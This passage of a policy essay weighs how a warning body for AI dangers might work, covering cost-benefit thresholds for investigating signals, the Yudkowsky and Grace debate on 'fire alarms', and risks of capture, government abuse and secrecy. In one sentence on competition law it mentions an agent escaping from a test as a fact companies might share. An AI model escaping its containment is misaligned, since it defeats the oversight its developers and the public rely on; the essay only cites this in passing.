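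A cheaper first step changes the result much more than lost trust does. Suppose that for $20 million, government testers can investigate a signal before anyone orders the full response. They recognise 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirm 5% of harmless signals, and the delay forfeits a tenth of what the response would have saved. Take a signal with a 1% chance of being real. The full response would not be worth ordering at once, because it would cost $2 billion to save an average of $1 billion. Investigating first is worth about $670 million on average:

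| Per signal | Average |
|---|---|
| Loss averted (1% × 90% × $90 billion) | $810 million |
| Full response, which 5.85% of investigations trigger | –$117 million |
| Investigation | –$20 million |
| Net saving | $673 million |

Out of 100 such signals, the public would see about six full responses, five of them false alarms. The same figures give a threshold for each step:

| Probability that the danger is real | Best course |
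|---|---|
| Below 0.15% | Keep watching |
| 0.15% to 9% | Investigate, and respond fully only if the danger is confirmed |
| Above 9% | Respond fully at once |

The investigation should thus begin at odds of about one in 660, far below the 2% that would justify the full response on its own. This is the strongest argument for graded warnings about AI. Most false alarms would reach only a few testers and engineers, and the public would hear of the rare cases that a check did not rule out.

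All these figures are invented, and the probability is the hardest to replace with a real one because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. A warning body would also be slow to correct a bad estimate from experience. If it issued 50 warnings, each correctly giving a 2% chance of catastrophe, there would still be a 36% chance that no catastrophe followed any of them. It would take about 150 warnings without a catastrophe to show with reasonable confidence that the true probability was below 2%. The body could learn faster by also forecasting smaller and more frequent events, such as whether a second developer will find the same fault within a month, and publishing how accurate those forecasts were.

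### Will there ever be a fire alarm for AI?

A low threshold is useful only if people act on the warning. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues that no future event will make everyone agree that it is time to act. He was one of the earliest writers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and was answering those who thought safety work could wait until AGI was clearly near.

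Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it. In other versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people fear looking foolish more than they fear the fire, so each stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety.

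A fire alarm ends this stalemate because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. It has this effect even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky thinks that AI will produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that works like an alarm, so people who wait for one will wait too long. He adds that waiting would be a poor plan even with a clear signal. If astronomers saw an alien ship due to land in thirty years, he argues, people would start preparing at once.

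A reader commenting on the essay used an analogy to explain why the danger might never seem to get closer. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that shows a 1. AI progress is less random, because test scores rise over time and allow some prediction, but people may still disagree about which score matters.

The record since 2017 partly supports Yudkowsky. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, such as winning at Go or creating art. AI systems managed them without causing general alarm. The page suggests a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a possible alarm, if enough people agreed on it beforehand. Leading systems have since reached that standard, according to Bengio and colleagues, but it did not serve as an alarm either.

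Grace (2021), a researcher who has surveyed AI experts about the future of their field, doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks societies usually respond to danger more gradually. Evidence accumulates, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it, so she would rather reduce that pressure than wait for an alarm or give up hope of one.

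Events in 2026 look more like Grace's account. The intrusions led to Easterly's article in August, the statement by 20 countries in September and the Paris Call in November, each of which made concern about AI more respectable. However, the process was slow, and so far it has produced promises to build alarms but no working international one. Grace concedes that such gradual escalation may be too slow.

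A reader's reply to *Beyond fire alarms*, the title under which Grace's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, argues that natural alarms may be rare for most dangers, so people should build artificial ones, which take money and effort to establish. Buildings have fire alarms because someone installed them, and people leave when they ring partly because they practised it at school. An official body with published thresholds and regular drills could provide both the alarm and the practice for AI. It would also help protect cautious people from blame, because an official who pauses a model under an agreed rule has less to fear from being wrong than one who does so on a hunch. Caviola and colleagues found that people hesitate to warn for fear of seeming alarmist, which suggests that this protection could matter a great deal.

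### Who controls the alarm

The companies that a central body watches would have the most to gain from influencing it. They could lobby over the wording of thresholds and hire the officials who enforce them. Easterly's council would be especially exposed because developers would sit on it alongside the people judging their incidents. Mehta would let company staff join the groups of defenders but exclude them from cases in which they have an interest. He also wants officials to wait before taking jobs at AI companies and to disclose private meetings with those companies. A central body would also need its own technical experts, or it would have to take the companies' word for what their models can do.

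Mehta warns that the government could also abuse the system by using safety reports to spy on companies' progress, force them to help intelligence agencies or punish those that had fallen out of favour. He would limit by law what officials may do with the reports, keep model weights and users' data out of them, and make the body's powers expire unless legislators renew them. These limits matter most at the start, because companies could join a voluntary system under a friendly government and later find a less friendly one in charge of it.

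Warnings about dangerous models can also serve national interests. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful new models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but criticised the order as nationalist, according to SecurityWeek. If other countries expect to lose access to the best AI after a warning, they will have a reason to dispute it, just as governments resist emergency declarations that could lead to border closures.

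A company might likewise report a rival's model to delay its release, or support a threshold that only large companies can afford to meet. Government evaluators could prevent the crudest abuse by repeating the test before anyone acts. Mehta also proposes scaling the requirements to a developer's size and its models' capabilities, so that small companies face little paperwork.

Competition law makes it harder for companies to run a warning system by themselves. Sharing a technical fact, such as how an agent escaped from a test, is usually easy to defend. An agreement among competitors to delay their next models is much riskier, because it restricts what they sell and could keep prices high, whatever the motive. A warning body could reduce this risk by circulating only the technical facts and letting each company decide alone whether to pause, or by having a government official with legal authority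 order the pause. The first approach may fail if no company wants to pause while its rivals continue, and the second needs a government willing to give the order.

Secrecy is harder to avoid, since a full public account of a dangerous capability could help someone use it. But if the body classifies every assessment, as Easterly proposes, outsiders cannot tell whether it is careful, captured or alarmist. The body could immediately publish the date and probability of each warning in a sealed form that nobody can alter later, and reveal the contents when the danger has passed. Outsiders could then count its false alarms and misses, even if they had to wait a year.
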